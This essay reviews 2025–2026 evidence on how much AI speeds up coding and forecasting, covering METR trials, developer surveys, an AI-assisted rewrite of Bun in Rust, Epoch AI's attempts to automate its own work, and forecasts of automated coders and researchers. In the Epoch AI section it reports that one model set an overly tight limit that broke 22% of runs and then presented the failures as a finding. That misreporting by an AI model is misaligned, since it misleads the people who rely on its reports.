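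In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They were 19% slower with AI, although they thought it was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Kulveit and Hadshar had suggested in 2023 that coding was arguably in a cyborg period. That period apparently hadn't started for these developers, though AI may already have been helping less experienced programmers.

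METR's follow-up (2026) used AI from late 2025. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than these estimates.

The trial probably understated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't speed up the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer enters only the tasks AI doesn't speed up, to avoid the risk of having to do the others without it, the measured saving is zero.

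METR has since tried a design in which no one has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows that better models make human-AI teams faster, but comparing two models can't show how much the people contributed.

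Surveys give higher figures. In one by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4–2 times as much value. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the year of the trial that found a slowdown. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

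Counting code has a different problem, because more code may not mean more useful work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

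### A rewrite in 11 days and a failed office test

Some of the largest gains come from rewriting existing programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. It took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner had thought rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines would take a small team a full year. If a small team means three people who each work 230 days a year, the rewrite needed about a sixtieth of the human labour.

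Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but there is outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) found signs that Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices, uses the new version.

The engineer can't have checked the new code line by line, because keeping up would have meant reading about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. But a rewrite is unusually easy to check automatically, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Anyone can give both versions the same input and compare the results.

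AI does much worse on work without such a check. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

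*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The result partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If evaluators drop each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. Work that scores 82% can also be very useful to someone who can fix the other 18%.

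### Why fast feedback matters

A programmer can often find out within seconds whether code works, while a forecaster may wait months for an outcome. This difference affects how AI learns and how it corrects its mistakes.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm. Forecasting has clear outcomes, but they are noisy and slow to arrive.

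An AI can also use a fast check while it works. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of writing a correct program on each attempt, and a test reliably recognises a correct one. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 89%

A forecaster can't pick the best of ten forecasts this way before the event happens. The usual alternative is to average them, which improved accuracy only slightly in Bridgewater's tests.

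Forecasting AI can avoid some of the wait by training on past events, as the merger system did, but the developer then has to prevent leakage. Training on past events works best where there are many similar cases. A shop produces new sales figures for thousands of products every day, while there are few wars to learn from. If feedback were all that mattered, AI should overtake people at forecasting demand long before geopolitics.

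However, bots running on general-purpose models matched Metaculus's Pros in 2026 on mostly geopolitical questions. Skills that models learn from tasks with fast feedback therefore seem to help with some tasks where feedback is slow. METR's update suggests this has limits. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

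### Which stage coding is in

Different kinds of work within the same software job appear to be at different stages. The work in the last row of the table goes beyond writing code, but many programmers and AI researchers do it too.

| Work | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Probable stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic charts | Epoch AI partly automates them | AI period, or close to it |
| Rewriting an existing program | One engineer supervised Claude through a 535,496-line rewrite | Late cyborg period |
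| Everyday software development | AI slowed experienced developers in 2025, but many now refuse to work without it | Cyborg period |
| Designing evaluations | METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Human period or early cyborg period |

These are judgements, because few of the studies compare people alone, AI alone and teams on the same work. For example, nobody repeated the Bun rewrite without an engineer, so we don't know how much supervision mattered. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's public Codex code fits a cyborg period. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, though the time estimates came from AI models.

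AI is level with top forecasters in tournaments but can't yet replace a software team. This doesn't show that AI overtook people at forecasting before coding, because a tournament is a narrow test, while replacing a team means doing a whole job. AI is already several times faster than people on the self-contained coding tasks it can complete, and forecasting for clients also involves choosing and wording the questions.

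### Automated coding before automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to pass people in a set order. It forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in early 2026) |
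| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 (all the update's authors, November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 (November 2026) |

The first date, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is outdated. In the group's model, AI automates coding before research, so a superhuman researcher in 2027 implies an automated coder by then too.

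The definitions of the coder and the researcher compare AI with people working without AI, so they describe crossovers, not the end of a cyborg period.

The group originally estimated the date of automated coding from METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that it isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, assuming the gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. If AI made engineers twice as fast today, four doublings would make them 17 times as fast.

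The latest forecasts depend mostly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% in even the group's most aggressive model.

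That is a large change to base on one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 based on observations from September, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. This is compatible with a superhuman researcher in 2027, but AI would first have to improve at the kind of judgement on which it has done worst.

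If the forecasts are right, AI will overtake people at coding first and at most other work soon after, because automated coders speed up AI research and automated researchers then improve AI at everything else. Domains that would have crossed over years apart could cross over within months of each other, which would count as a single crossover. But faster research can't make elections or epidemics happen sooner, so AI could overtake people at forecasting them well before there were enough outcomes to prove it.
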